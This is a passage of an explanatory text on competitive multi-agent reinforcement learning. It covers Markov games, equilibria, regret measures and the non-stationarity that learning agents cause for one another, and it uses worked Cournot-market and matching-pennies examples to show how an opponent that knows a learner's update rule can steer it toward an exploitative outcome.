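# Non-stationary learning in competitive multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how adversaries steer learners to stable but exploitative outcomes

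## Games, learners and equilibria

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that have brought high rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents into one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what all of them do. For example, two hotels on the same street might each use a program that learns what to charge for a room. As one program learns, it changes the market that the other is trying to learn. Researchers call this difficulty non-stationarity.

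Someone who knows how a rival's program learns can choose actions for their effect on what it learns next. This is called steering, and it may bring the program to a rest point that costs its owner money. A rest point is a joint behaviour that the learning rules no longer change. The party who steers for gain at the learner's expense is the attacker (many papers say "optimizer" or "leader"), and the learner is the victim.

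"Competitive" here covers markets and auctions as well as games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Several of the main results hold in only one of these two settings.

### Matrix games and Markov games

In a matrix game, each player picks one action from a finite list at the same time, and a table gives every player's reward for each combination of actions, called a joint action. Rock-paper-scissors is a matrix game with a three-by-three table. In a repeated matrix game, the players use the same table every round and may base their choices on earlier rounds. A strategy (in reinforcement learning, a policy) assigns a probability to each action. It is pure if one action has probability 1 and mixed otherwise.

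Most problems outside the textbook also have a situation that changes as people act: stock runs down, pieces move across a board. Markov games, also called stochastic games, add this. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define a Markov game by these components:

- a set of states s;
- a set of actions for each agent i, so that a joint action **a** lists one action per agent;
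- a horizon H, the number of steps the game lasts;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, **a**), the chance of moving to state s′ after joint action **a** in state s (these may differ from step to step);
- one reward function rᵢ(s, **a**) for each agent.

In a Markov game, the next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, so no agent alone controls its own results. A Markov game with a single state reduces to a repeated matrix game, and one with a single agent reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of ordinary reinforcement learning.

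A two-player game is zero-sum if r₂ = −r₁ everywhere, as in chess or two-player poker. In a general-sum game, the reward functions need not be related in this way. For example, two airlines compete for the same passengers, but a price war hurts both, so their game is general-sum. Most markets are also general-sum, as are most auctions if the seller's revenue counts as a reward.

### Best response, Nash equilibrium and a market with two firms

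A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most when the strategies of all the other players are fixed. In a Markov game, fixing the others' policies and averaging their actions out of the rewards and transitions leaves a single-agent Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve. A Nash equilibrium is a joint strategy in which every player is best-responding to the rest, so no player gains by deviating alone.

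A small market shows how this works. Two firms sell the same good and choose their outputs, x₁ and x₂, at the same time. The price is 12 minus total output (as long as that is positive) and production costs nothing. Firm 1's profit is

x₁ · (12 − x₁ − x₂).

Producing a little more brings in the price of the extra units but lowers the price of everything firm 1 already sells. The two effects balance where the derivative, 12 − 2x₁ − x₂, equals zero. The best response is therefore

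x₁ = (12 − x₂) / 2,

and firm 2's is the same with the subscripts exchanged. The only pair that satisfies both equations is x₁ = x₂ = 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. As a check, a firm that moves alone from 4 to 3, or from 4 to 5, earns 15.

Economists call this a Cournot duopoly, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed two sellers of spring water in 1838. It is also a common test bed for learning algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses a version with a price of 10 minus total output and a unit cost of 1, which gives each firm an equilibrium output of 3 and a profit of 9. *DiffNash* (2026), which tests a method for computing equilibria, uses the same numbers in several markets at once and proves that the equilibrium is unique. The same proof applies to the game above. A firm's profit is linear in its rival's output, so only the rival's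 average output matters, and there is exactly one best reply to any average. Players at a Nash equilibrium randomise only among best replies, so neither firm randomises, and the solution to the two equations is the only equilibrium.

That argument holds only if the firms can choose any output. When *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* restricts them to whole numbers, two lopsided equilibria appear beside the symmetric one, at (2, 4) and (4, 2). The same restriction makes (3, 5) and (5, 3) equilibria in the game where price is 12 minus total output, with profits of 12 for the smaller firm and 20 for the larger. Simple learning programs usually choose from a short list of outputs, so these extra equilibria are relevant to them.

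The two firms' game is general-sum because their total profit depends on how much they produce. They earn 32 in total at the Nash equilibrium, but if both cut output to 3, they earn 18 each, or 36 in total. This second outcome is not an equilibrium, because either firm could then raise its output to 4.5, its best response to 3, and earn 20.25, while the other's profit would fall to 13.5.

### Correlation and commitment

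General-sum games often have several Nash equilibria that pay the players very differently. In the game called Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to stay on course or swerve. The row player's reward comes first:

| | Stay | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Swerve** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver stays and the other swerves. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each driver stays with probability one third and earns about 4.67 on average.

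Suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells without a crash, each with equal probability, and tells each driver only that driver's own part. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to stay or to swerve, and expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from staying. A driver told to stay knows that the other will swerve, and does best to obey. Both therefore obey and earn 5 on average, more than in the mixed equilibrium. This is a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions in which no player expects to gain by deviating from the recommendation they hear. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition, in which each player must decide before hearing a recommendation whether to follow the mediator or commit to one fixed action, and following must be at least as good. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium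 is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

The weaker concepts are attractive in practice because coarse correlated equilibria are often easy to compute, while computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-hard, as Chen and colleagues note. PPAD-hardness means that computer scientists expect no fast general method to exist. Hartline (2026) argues in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that if a central algorithm with access to the whole payoff table cannot find a Nash equilibrium quickly, players who learn by interacting cannot be expected to do so either. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception. Linear programming solves the matrix version, and all three kinds of equilibrium give a player the same payoff, called the value of the game.

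Stackelberg games drop the assumption that the players move simultaneously. A leader publicly commits to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, and a follower best-responds to it, breaking any tie in the leader's favour. The leader's best commitment and the follower's reply form the Stackelberg equilibrium, and the leader's payoff there is the Stackelberg value. In Chicken the leader commits to staying, the follower swerves, and the value is 7. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, point out that the leader never does worse this way than in a Nash equilibrium and often does better. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a player can secure nearly the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner (defined below). In zero-sum games commitment brings no advantage, because by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 the Stackelberg value equals the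 Nash payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who plays uniformly at random has an expected payoff of zero whether or not they announce the strategy.

### Regret

Equilibrium is a property of strategies and leaves open how anyone arrives at them. Regret is a property of a record of play, so one can measure it for any learner, whatever the opponent does. Suppose that in round t the learner played aₜ and the opponent bₜ, and write u(a, b) for the learner's reward. Over T rounds,

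external regret = maxₐ Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

swap regret = max_f Σₜ [u(f(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

External regret compares the learner's total payoff with what the best single action would have earned if played in every round. Swap regret compares it with what the learner would have earned under the best rule that replaces each action, wherever the learner used it, with some fixed alternative ("whenever you played Paper, play Rock instead"). Dividing either regret by the number of rounds, T, gives the average regret per round. A learner is no-regret if its average external regret goes to zero as T grows, against any opponent.

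The two measures can come apart after only two rounds. Hartline uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie costs both players 6. Let the learner play Paper against Scissors and then Scissors against Paper:

| Learner's play | Round 1 (against Scissors) | Round 2 (against Paper) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, then Scissors (actual) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always Rock | 1 | −1 | 0 |
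| Always Paper | −1 | −6 | −7 |
| Always Scissors | −6 | 1 | −5 |
| Rock in place of Paper | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No fixed action would have beaten the learner's actual total, so its external regret is 0. Replacing Paper with Rock would have raised the total by 2, so its swap regret is 2. If the players repeat these two rounds forever, the learner's external regret stays at zero while its swap regret grows by an average of 1 per round.

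Regret connects learning to equilibrium. Suppose that, after a finished run of play, a mediator draws one joint action at random from the list of those played and recommends it to the players. Hartline shows that these recommendations form a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has external regret, and a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has swap regret. The two rounds in the table form a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one, since a player told to play Paper would know that the opponent was about to play Scissors. The result applies to the whole history, and the players' current behaviour may keep cycling.

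Both formulas hold the opponent's actions bₜ fixed. They measure regret against what another action would have earned facing the same moves, and leave out how the opponent would have reacted to it. A firm can have no regret about its output and still have done badly, if some other output would have led its rival to produce less.

### Three kinds of learner

Game theory usually assumes that the players know the rewards, but learning agents generally do not. They have to learn from the rewards they receive and sometimes from the other agents' actions.

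**Q-learning** keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for the long-run reward of each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the learner moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. Most of the time the learner takes the action with the highest estimate, and with a small probability ε it tries one at random. For a single agent in a fixed environment the estimates converge to the correct values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

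**Policy gradient** methods directly adjust the policy's parameters, often the weights of a neural network. After each batch of experience, the learner changes them slightly to make actions that did better than expected more probable. In the two-firm game, the simplest version treats each firm's output as its parameter and moves it in the direction that raises the firm's profit. Firm 1's update is x₁ ← x₁ + η(12 − 2x₁ − x₂), where η is a small step size. If both firms start at 3, the bracket equals 3 and both increase output. At 4 and 4 it equals zero, so the Nash equilibrium is a rest point of this rule.

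**Multiplicative weights** gives each action a weight that grows with the total reward the action would have earned so far, and picks actions with probability proportional to weight. In Hartline's version, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the weight is (1 + ε) raised to the power of that total, where ε is a learning rate. With ε = 1 and two actions whose totals are 3 and 1, the weights are 8 and 2, so the learner picks the first action with probability 0.8. With k actions and a well-chosen ε, the expected average external regret after T rounds is at most 2√(ln k / T), which is about 0.02 for three actions and 10,000 rounds.

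The randomness is essential because an opponent who can predict a deterministic learner can give the chosen action a reward of 0 in every round and all the others a reward of 1. The learner then gets 0 in total, while some fixed action would have received at least half the maximum. The basic rule also requires the learner to observe the rewards that the unchosen actions would have given. A variant called Exp3 needs only the chosen action's reward. It occasionally explores at random, and it divides each observed reward by the probability of choosing the action that produced it, which makes the reward estimates correct on average.

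Multiplicative weights is the standard example of a mean-based learner, one that nearly always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Its regret guarantee holds against any opponent. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning assumes that the environment does not change. An agent that runs Q-learning or a plain policy gradient in a game usually treats the other agents as a fixed part of the environment, which makes it a naive learner. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) studies naive learners in a dynamic Cournot market where prices adjust slowly. Each firm fits a single-agent model to noisy observations, and the model is wrong because it does not account for a rival that is also learning.

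## Non-stationarity: how each learner changes the problem the others face

### The induced decision problem

The rules of a Markov game stay the same during play, but an agent learning in the game still faces a changing problem.

Suppose that agent 2 follows a policy π₂(b | s), the probability of action b in state s. Averaging over agent 2's actions leaves agent 1 with a reward function and transition probabilities that depend only on the state and on its own action a:

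r̄(s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) r₁(s, a, b),

P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

Together with the states and agent 1's actions, these form a Markov decision process called the induced decision problem. Both formulas contain π₂, so each time agent 2 updates its policy, agent 1 faces a new problem with the same states and actions but different rewards and transitions. This is the non-stationarity of multi-agent learning. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) write out the same decomposition for Q-values and identify the other agents' joint policy as the component that changes.

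At the Nash equilibrium of the two-firm market, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If firm 2 then cuts its output to 2, firm 1's profit becomes x₁(10 − x₁), which peaks at 25 when firm 1 produces 5. Demand and costs have not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change even while its own policy stays fixed. Here, firm 1 would earn 24 instead of 16 if it stayed at 4.

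In a Markov decision process, the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next. This can fail when agent 2 is learning, because its policy depends on everything it has experienced, which the state s does not record. If agent 2 has learned different things in two runs of play, the same action by agent 1 in the same state has different results. *The World of Independent Learners Is Not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) gives formal conditions under which this happens.

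### Where the convergence proof fails

The single-agent guarantee for Q-learning relies on an operator that never changes. Write F for the operation that turns a table of estimates Q into the table

(FQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

The correct values Q* are the only table that F leaves unchanged. F also shrinks errors. If every entry of Q is within D of its correct value, every entry of FQ is within γD. A Q-learner is not given r and P, so it cannot apply F directly, but it can use each observed reward and next state to compute a noisy estimate of one entry of FQ, with noise that averages to zero.

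*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) explains how John Tsitsiklis's 1994 proof combines these facts. If the learner keeps updating every entry and its step size α shrinks at a suitable rate, the effect of the noise fades and the largest error eventually falls below a bound just above γD. Repeating the argument from this smaller bound shows that the error converges to zero.

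The restart step fails in a game, where r and P are really r̄ and P̄. Every update by agent 2 therefore replaces F with another operator that has a different table of correct values. Each operator still shrinks errors relative to its own table, but the learner may be further from the new table than it ever was from the old one. The shrinking step size then slows agent 1's adjustment, because the later agent 2 changes, the less agent 1 moves in response. The guarantee holds again if agent 2's policy eventually converges, but this proof doesn't show that either agent's policy will converge when both are learning.

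Policy gradient methods have the same problem. Suppose both firms start at an output of 3, where each earns 18, and use a step size of 0.1. Both move to 3.3. If only one firm moved, it would earn 18.81. Because both move, each earns 17.82, less than before, even though both computed their gradients correctly. Smaller policy changes do less damage. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) derives a bound on how far policy changes in one group of agents can shift the objectives of the agents outside it.

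Foerster and colleagues note that independent Q-learning, in which every agent is a naive learner, often works well in practice even without the guarantee. But the evidence they cite comes from a survey of cooperative games, where no agent gains from another's mistakes.

### A Q-learner in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matching player wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent gets the reverse. If the opponent shows heads with probability p, the matching player's expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for heads and 1 − 2p for tails. The expected payoff for heads is therefore +0.6 when p = 0.8 and −0.6 when p = 0.2.

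Let the opponent play heads 80% of the time for 100 rounds and 20% of the time for the next 100. The game has one state and no round affects the next, so the Q-learning update reduces to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)). Suppose first that α is 1/n at the n-th update, which satisfies the conditions of the convergence proof and makes each estimate a plain average of all rewards so far. After 100 rounds the estimate for heads is about 0.6. It then falls slowly, and k rounds after the switch it is about

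0.6 × (100 − k) / (100 + k).

This stays positive until k = 100. Ignoring exploration and luck, the learner therefore plays heads for the whole second phase and loses the 60 points it won in the first. At round 200 it estimates the value of both coins at 0, although tails is worth 0.6 a round. Switching coins when the opponent did would have earned 120. The learner's external regret is still about zero, because playing either coin in every round would also have earned nothing.

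A constant α gives old rewards less and less weight. With α = 0.1, a learner that updates both estimates every round changes coins about 7 rounds after the switch. It can update both because the two coins' rewards are always opposite. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the coin it has just played. If it explores in one round out of ten, it needs roughly 23 rounds, since its estimate for tails stays near −0.6 until it tries tails. But with a constant α, the estimates never settle. Even against an opponent who never changes, the estimate for heads fluctuates around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

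### Why stored experience goes stale

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network and usually trains it on random batches from a replay memory, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state). The learner can then use each transition many times. In a game, though, every stored transition reflects the policies the other agents had at the time. If the memory holds 100 rounds from each phase of matching pennies, training moves the network's values for both coins towards 0, and repeated training on the same memory does not help.

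Foerster and colleagues tested two remedies. One, importance sampling, weights each stored transition by the probability of the other agents' actions under their current policies, divided by the probability under their policies at the time. In the coin example, a stored round from the first phase gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 if the opponent showed heads and 0.8/0.2 = 4 if it showed tails. The weighted average reward for heads is then

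0.8 × 0.25 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 × (−1) = −0.6,

which is correct for the second phase. But a few heavily weighted rounds dominate the average, so 100 old rounds are worth only about 22 fresh ones. With more agents the weight is a product of one ratio per agent, and the noise can get much worse.

The other remedy labels each transition with a "fingerprint", which here consists of the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time. The network takes this label as an extra input, so it can learn different values for different stages of training.

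The experiments used StarCraft fights of three marines against three and five against five. A separate learner controlled each marine on one side, and the game's built-in AI controlled the other side. Plain replay beat no replay, so even stale data had some use. For networks without memory of earlier observations, importance sampling helped slightly and fingerprints helped a great deal. The gains were smaller for recurrent networks, which have that memory, and in the three-marine fights neither remedy helped them. Recurrent networks could partly infer the stage of training from how random their teammates' movements were. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends fingerprints.

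Importance sampling requires access to the other agents' policies, and these fingerprints rely on a shared training schedule. A developer who trains a whole team has both, but a hotel whose pricing program competes with a rival's has no access to the rival's policy and shares no training schedule with it.

### Drift, reaction and attack

A learner's problem can change for reasons unrelated to the learner. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) models this outside drift as a sequence of Markov decision processes, where neither the processes nor the times of the switches depend on the learner's actions. For example, suppose a machine shows heads 80% of the time for 100 rounds, then 20% of the time for the next 100, and keeps alternating. Against this machine, the constant-step learner that updates both coins plays the wrong coin for about 7 rounds in every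 100 and averages about 0.52 a round.

Another learner's reaction differs because the first learner's own behaviour causes it. If the opponent is also a Q-learner, trying only to raise its own reward, it moves to tails because the matching player has been playing heads. The matching player then follows, and the two may chase each other in cycles. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) separates this kind of change from change in the environment itself and adds that the effect is stronger when agents know less about one another's policies.

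An attacker chooses its changes for their effect on the learner. An opponent that knows the constant-step rule and sees every coin can compute the learner's estimates, predict its next coin and show the opposite one. The learner then loses 1 in every round in which it does not explore. The rule coped well with drift, but against this opponent it does far worse than tossing a fair coin, which averages 0 against any opponent.

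The learner may have difficulty telling which of these is happening, because in each case it observes that playing heads used to earn a reward and no longer does.

### Why guarantees against an oblivious adversary are not enough

In learning theory, an adversary is oblivious if its moves do not depend on what the learner does. Outside drift fits this definition, but reaction and attack do not. Dinh, Mguni and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Summary of Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* that most no-regret methods for changing decision problems assume an oblivious adversary, which limits their use when agents learn simultaneously.

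Some guarantees, including the one for multiplicative weights, hold against adaptive opponents as well, but external regret still leaves out how the opponent would have reacted to other actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore proposed policy regret, which compares the learner with a fixed policy played from the start, including the reactions which that policy would have caused. If f gives the opponent's response to the learner's policies so far and V is the learner's expected reward, then

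policy regret = max_π Σₜ [V(π, f(π, …, π)) − V(πₜ, f(π₁, …, πₜ))].

Suppose firm 2 always best-responds to firm 1's previous output. If firm 1 produces 4 in every round, firm 2 does too, and firm 1 earns 16. Its external regret is zero, since 4 is the best reply to 4. If it had produced 6 in every round, firm 2 would have settled at 3 and firm 1 would have earned 18. Its policy regret is therefore about 2 per round.

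*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a player with no policy regret must also have no external regret. This market shows that the answer is no, so policy regret is not simply a stricter standard. If firm 1 always produces 6, it has essentially no policy regret, but against a rival fixed at 3 it could have earned 20.25 per round by producing 4.5, so its external regret is 2.25 per round.

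Low policy regret is harder to achieve. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves that for any learner there is a game and an opponent with unlimited memory that make policy regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes. The proof uses an opponent that remembers the learner's policy in the first episode, so the learner can never undo a wrong start. Even if the opponent has limited memory and reacts by a fixed rule, the learner may still have to try its policies more or less one by one. A game with 2 actions, 4 states and 5 steps already has 2²⁰ deterministic policies, about a million.

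Learning becomes feasible if the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies. Policy regret then grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this result to games in which the players see only part of the state. Its algorithm keeps the same policy for enough episodes to observe the opponent's reaction, but changes it early if the data contradict its model. Dinh and colleagues obtain a square-root bound in zero-sum games by assuming that the adversary runs a no-regret algorithm. These results all assume that the opponent reacts in a known kind of way, and an attacker that is free to choose its behaviour has no reason to meet their conditions.

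### How learners cope

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorted the algorithms of the time into five families. The last column of the table applies each family to the matching player.

| Family | Assumption about the opponent | In matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | It never changes | Average all past rewards |
| Forget | Recent behaviour is the best guide | Use a constant step size |
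| Respond to a target | It belongs to a known class | Assume the worst and play each coin half the time |
| Learn a model | It changes rarely enough to identify each policy | Recognise the 80% and 20% phases and keep a reply to each |
| Theory of mind | It reasons about the learner | Expect it to expect heads, and so play tails |

The survey puts Q-learning in the "ignore" family, along with Exp3, since Exp3's adversary fixes the rewards before play begins. Its main example of forgetting is WoLF-PHC, which Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso published in 2002. WoLF stands for "win or learn fast". The learner compares its current policy with the average of its past policies, taking small steps when the current one is doing better and large steps when it is doing worse. The method was meant to converge when every player uses it, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues warn that the convergence guarantee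 disappears if the opponent behaves differently. The other families also do badly when their assumptions are wrong; for example, a learner with a reply ready for each of three known strategies does badly against a fourth.

Later work varies the learning speed within a single agent. In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), each agent quickly updates its estimates of what its actions are worth now, and much more slowly its estimates of what future states are worth. The slower estimates stay almost constant while the agent tracks its opponent's current strategy. If both players in a two-player zero-sum Markov game learn this way, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, even though neither sees the other's actions. If only one does, it converges to a best response, provided the opponent's strategy settles down. *Online Change-point Detection for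 Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes more recent rules for cooperative agents, some with several learning speeds and others that adapt quickly when a teammate suddenly changes policy.

Centralised training removes much of the problem because one program has access to every agent's actions during training and estimates a value for each joint action. In matching pennies, the value of heads against heads is always +1, whatever the opponent's habits, so old data about it stay accurate. A player who knows all the payoffs still has to predict the opponent's next move, however. In longer games, the value of a joint action also depends on how everyone will play later. The method suits developers who control all the agents or have a simulator of the game, but competing firms have neither.

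Opponent models try to make that prediction. Lin and colleagues identify two obstacles. The opponent's policy drifts while the learner gathers data on it, and the opponent may be modelling the learner in turn. They avoid having to infer the opponent's policy by writing policies as readable source code. A large language model reads the opponent's program and writes a best response to it, then revises that response using game results and software tests. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. A competitor would have good reason to keep its code private, because a rival who can read a policy can exploit it.

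### Predictable change

Another learner's changes follow from its learning rule and its experience, whereas outside drift may be impossible to foresee. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) includes this dependence in its model of the game by adding the agents' policy parameters and update rules to the usual states and actions. One agent's action affects a second agent's reward, the second agent uses that reward in its update, and the update determines its next policy.

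An agent that knows the other's learning rule and can track its parameters θ can make the problem stationary again by treating the pair (s, θ) as the state. It then faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its actions influence how the other agent learns, so steering that agent becomes a planning problem.

Suppose both firms in the two-firm market start at the Nash equilibrium output of 4. Firm 1 then raises its output to 6 and holds it there, while firm 2 follows the gradient rule x₂ ← x₂ + 0.1(12 − 2x₂ − x₁). Firm 2's output falls to 3.8, then 3.64, and eventually approaches 3. Firm 1's profit initially drops from 16 to 12, but it exceeds 16 after five updates and approaches 18, while firm 2's approaches 9. Firm 1 does not need to know firm 2's step size, which affects only how long this takes, provided it is small enough for firm 2's output to converge.

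## Where learners settle: convergence, cycles and the choice among equilibria

When firm 1 held its output at 6, firm 2 faced a fixed problem and settled at 3. If both firms keep learning, they may never settle at all. "Convergence" can then refer to three different claims:

- the players' strategies, averaged over all rounds so far, approach a limit;
- the strategies the players are using now approach a limit (many papers call this last-iterate convergence);
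- the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

Averages can converge while current strategies keep moving, and either can converge to something other than a Nash equilibrium.

### Cycling in matching pennies

Let p be the probability that the matching player shows heads and q the probability that the opponent does. The matching player's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the opponent's is the negative of that. If both use the gradient rule with a step size of 0.05, the updates are

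p ← p + 0.2(q − ½), q ← q − 0.2(p − ½).

The only Nash equilibrium is p = q = ½. The matching player shifts towards the side the opponent shows more often, and the opponent shifts away from the side the matching player shows more often, so the pair (p, q) circles around the equilibrium. Each step follows the tangent of the circle and ends slightly outside it, which increases the squared distance from the equilibrium by 4%. If the players start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, then after 85 steps p is about 0.25 and q about 0.96. The averages of p and q over those 85 rounds are 0.47 and 0.48, close to the equilibrium, but an opponent who knew the current p of 0.25 could show heads and win 0.5 a round on average.

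Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, analysed a closely related gradient rule that adds up all past payoffs. They proved that, unless play starts exactly at the equilibrium, at least one player is always using a pure strategy from some point on. The averages still converge to the equilibrium, even though the step size never shrinks. The proof follows the payoff totals as they circle. Each circuit is wider than the last by a roughly constant amount and takes time proportional to its width, so T rounds contain about √T circuits. Each circuit adds a bounded amount of regret, so average regret goes to zero.

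Multiplicative weights has the same problem. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of rules that includes it, in the limit of infinitely small steps. In zero-sum games like matching pennies, almost every path of play repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. Average regret still falls in proportion to 1/t, so low regret doesn't show that play has settled. With steps of ordinary size, multiplicative weights spirals outwards, as the gradient rule does.

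"Optimistic" rules can reverse the spiral with a small change. They count the newest payoff twice and subtract the one before it, which amounts to predicting the opponent's next move from the latest change. In the example above, the distance from the equilibrium then shrinks by about 2% a step instead of growing by about 2%. The optimistic version of multiplicative weights also converges in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium, but Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that this can take extremely long when the equilibrium gives some action a very small probability. The players then spend many rounds close to pure strategies, where the algorithm makes very little progress per step.

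Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, avoid this by having each player play the running average of the strategies a learning algorithm recommends. Payoffs in a two-player matrix game are linear in the opponent's strategy, so each player can use the payoffs against the opponent's averages to calculate what it would have earned against the strategy most recently recommended to the opponent. The player then passes these calculated payoffs to the algorithm.

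Convergence is harder for learners who see only their own payoffs. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), the error of their average play after t rounds can fall as fast as t^(−1/2), but no high-probability guarantee for their current strategies can beat t^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for average play and 100 million for current strategies. The paper also gives an algorithm that closes this gap if each player sees the opponent's actions as well. All these guarantees assume that both players run the prescribed algorithm.

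### No regret in general-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, no-regret learners' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. In general-sum games, having no regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a proof that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative no matter what the opponent does.

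Hartline's variant of rock-paper-scissors, where each player gets −6 for a tie, can be extended to show this. Give each player three extra actions, Rock+, Paper+ and Scissors+, which work like the originals but earn the player 0.1 more, so the originals are strictly dominated. Suppose a mediator picks uniformly among the six combinations in which the players use different original actions. Both players then earn 0 on average. A player who always played Rock+ instead would tie a third of the time and earn −1.9 on average, and no other fixed action does better, so neither player has external regret. Both have swap regret, because replacing Rock with Rock+ wherever it occurs would gain 0.1 each time. The no-regret guarantee alone does not rule out this outcome, but multiplicative weights would not settle there, because the weight of Rock+ keeps growing relative to that of Rock.

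The two-firm market behaves better because it is strongly monotone. Write gᵢ(x) for the derivative of firm i's profit with respect to its own output when the outputs are x. A game is strongly monotone if there is some μ > 0 such that, for any two joint outputs x and y,

Σᵢ (gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y))(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ −μ Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Under this condition, small enough gradient steps bring any two starting points closer together. In the market, gᵢ is 12 minus twice the firm's own output minus its rival's. If d₁ and d₂ are the differences in the two firms' outputs, the left side equals −(d₁² + d₂²) − (d₁ + d₂)², so the condition holds with μ = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the Nash equilibrium shrinks by at least 10% a step. In matching pennies the left side is exactly zero, which is why the players circle. Cai and colleagues describe a common remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the payoffs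 to make a zero-sum game strongly monotone. Simple gradient learning then converges quickly, but to the equilibrium of the modified game.

Strong monotonicity helps gradient learners more than it helps no-regret learners in general. Suppose the firms alternate between outputs of (5, 3) and (3, 5). Each earns 20 and 12 in turn, or 16 on average. The best fixed output against a rival that averages 4 also earns 16, so neither firm has any external regret and the alternation can continue forever. In this market, if both firms' regret vanishes, each firm's average output must approach 4 and total output must stay close to 8 in nearly every round, but the firms' shares can keep changing.

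### What no learning rule can guarantee

A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments can depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. All the rules described so far are uncoupled. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule in which players respond only to current strategies can guarantee stable convergence to a Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one such equilibrium.

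One of their proofs uses three players who each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Each player gets 1 for differing and 0 for matching, so in equilibrium everyone shows heads half the time. Now suppose player 3 gets 1.1 instead of 1 for showing heads when player 1 shows tails. Player 3 will randomise only if heads and tails have the same expected payoff, which requires player 1 to show heads with probability x such that 1.1(1 − x) = x, or x ≈ 0.524. Changing only player 3's payoffs therefore changes player 1's equilibrium strategy.

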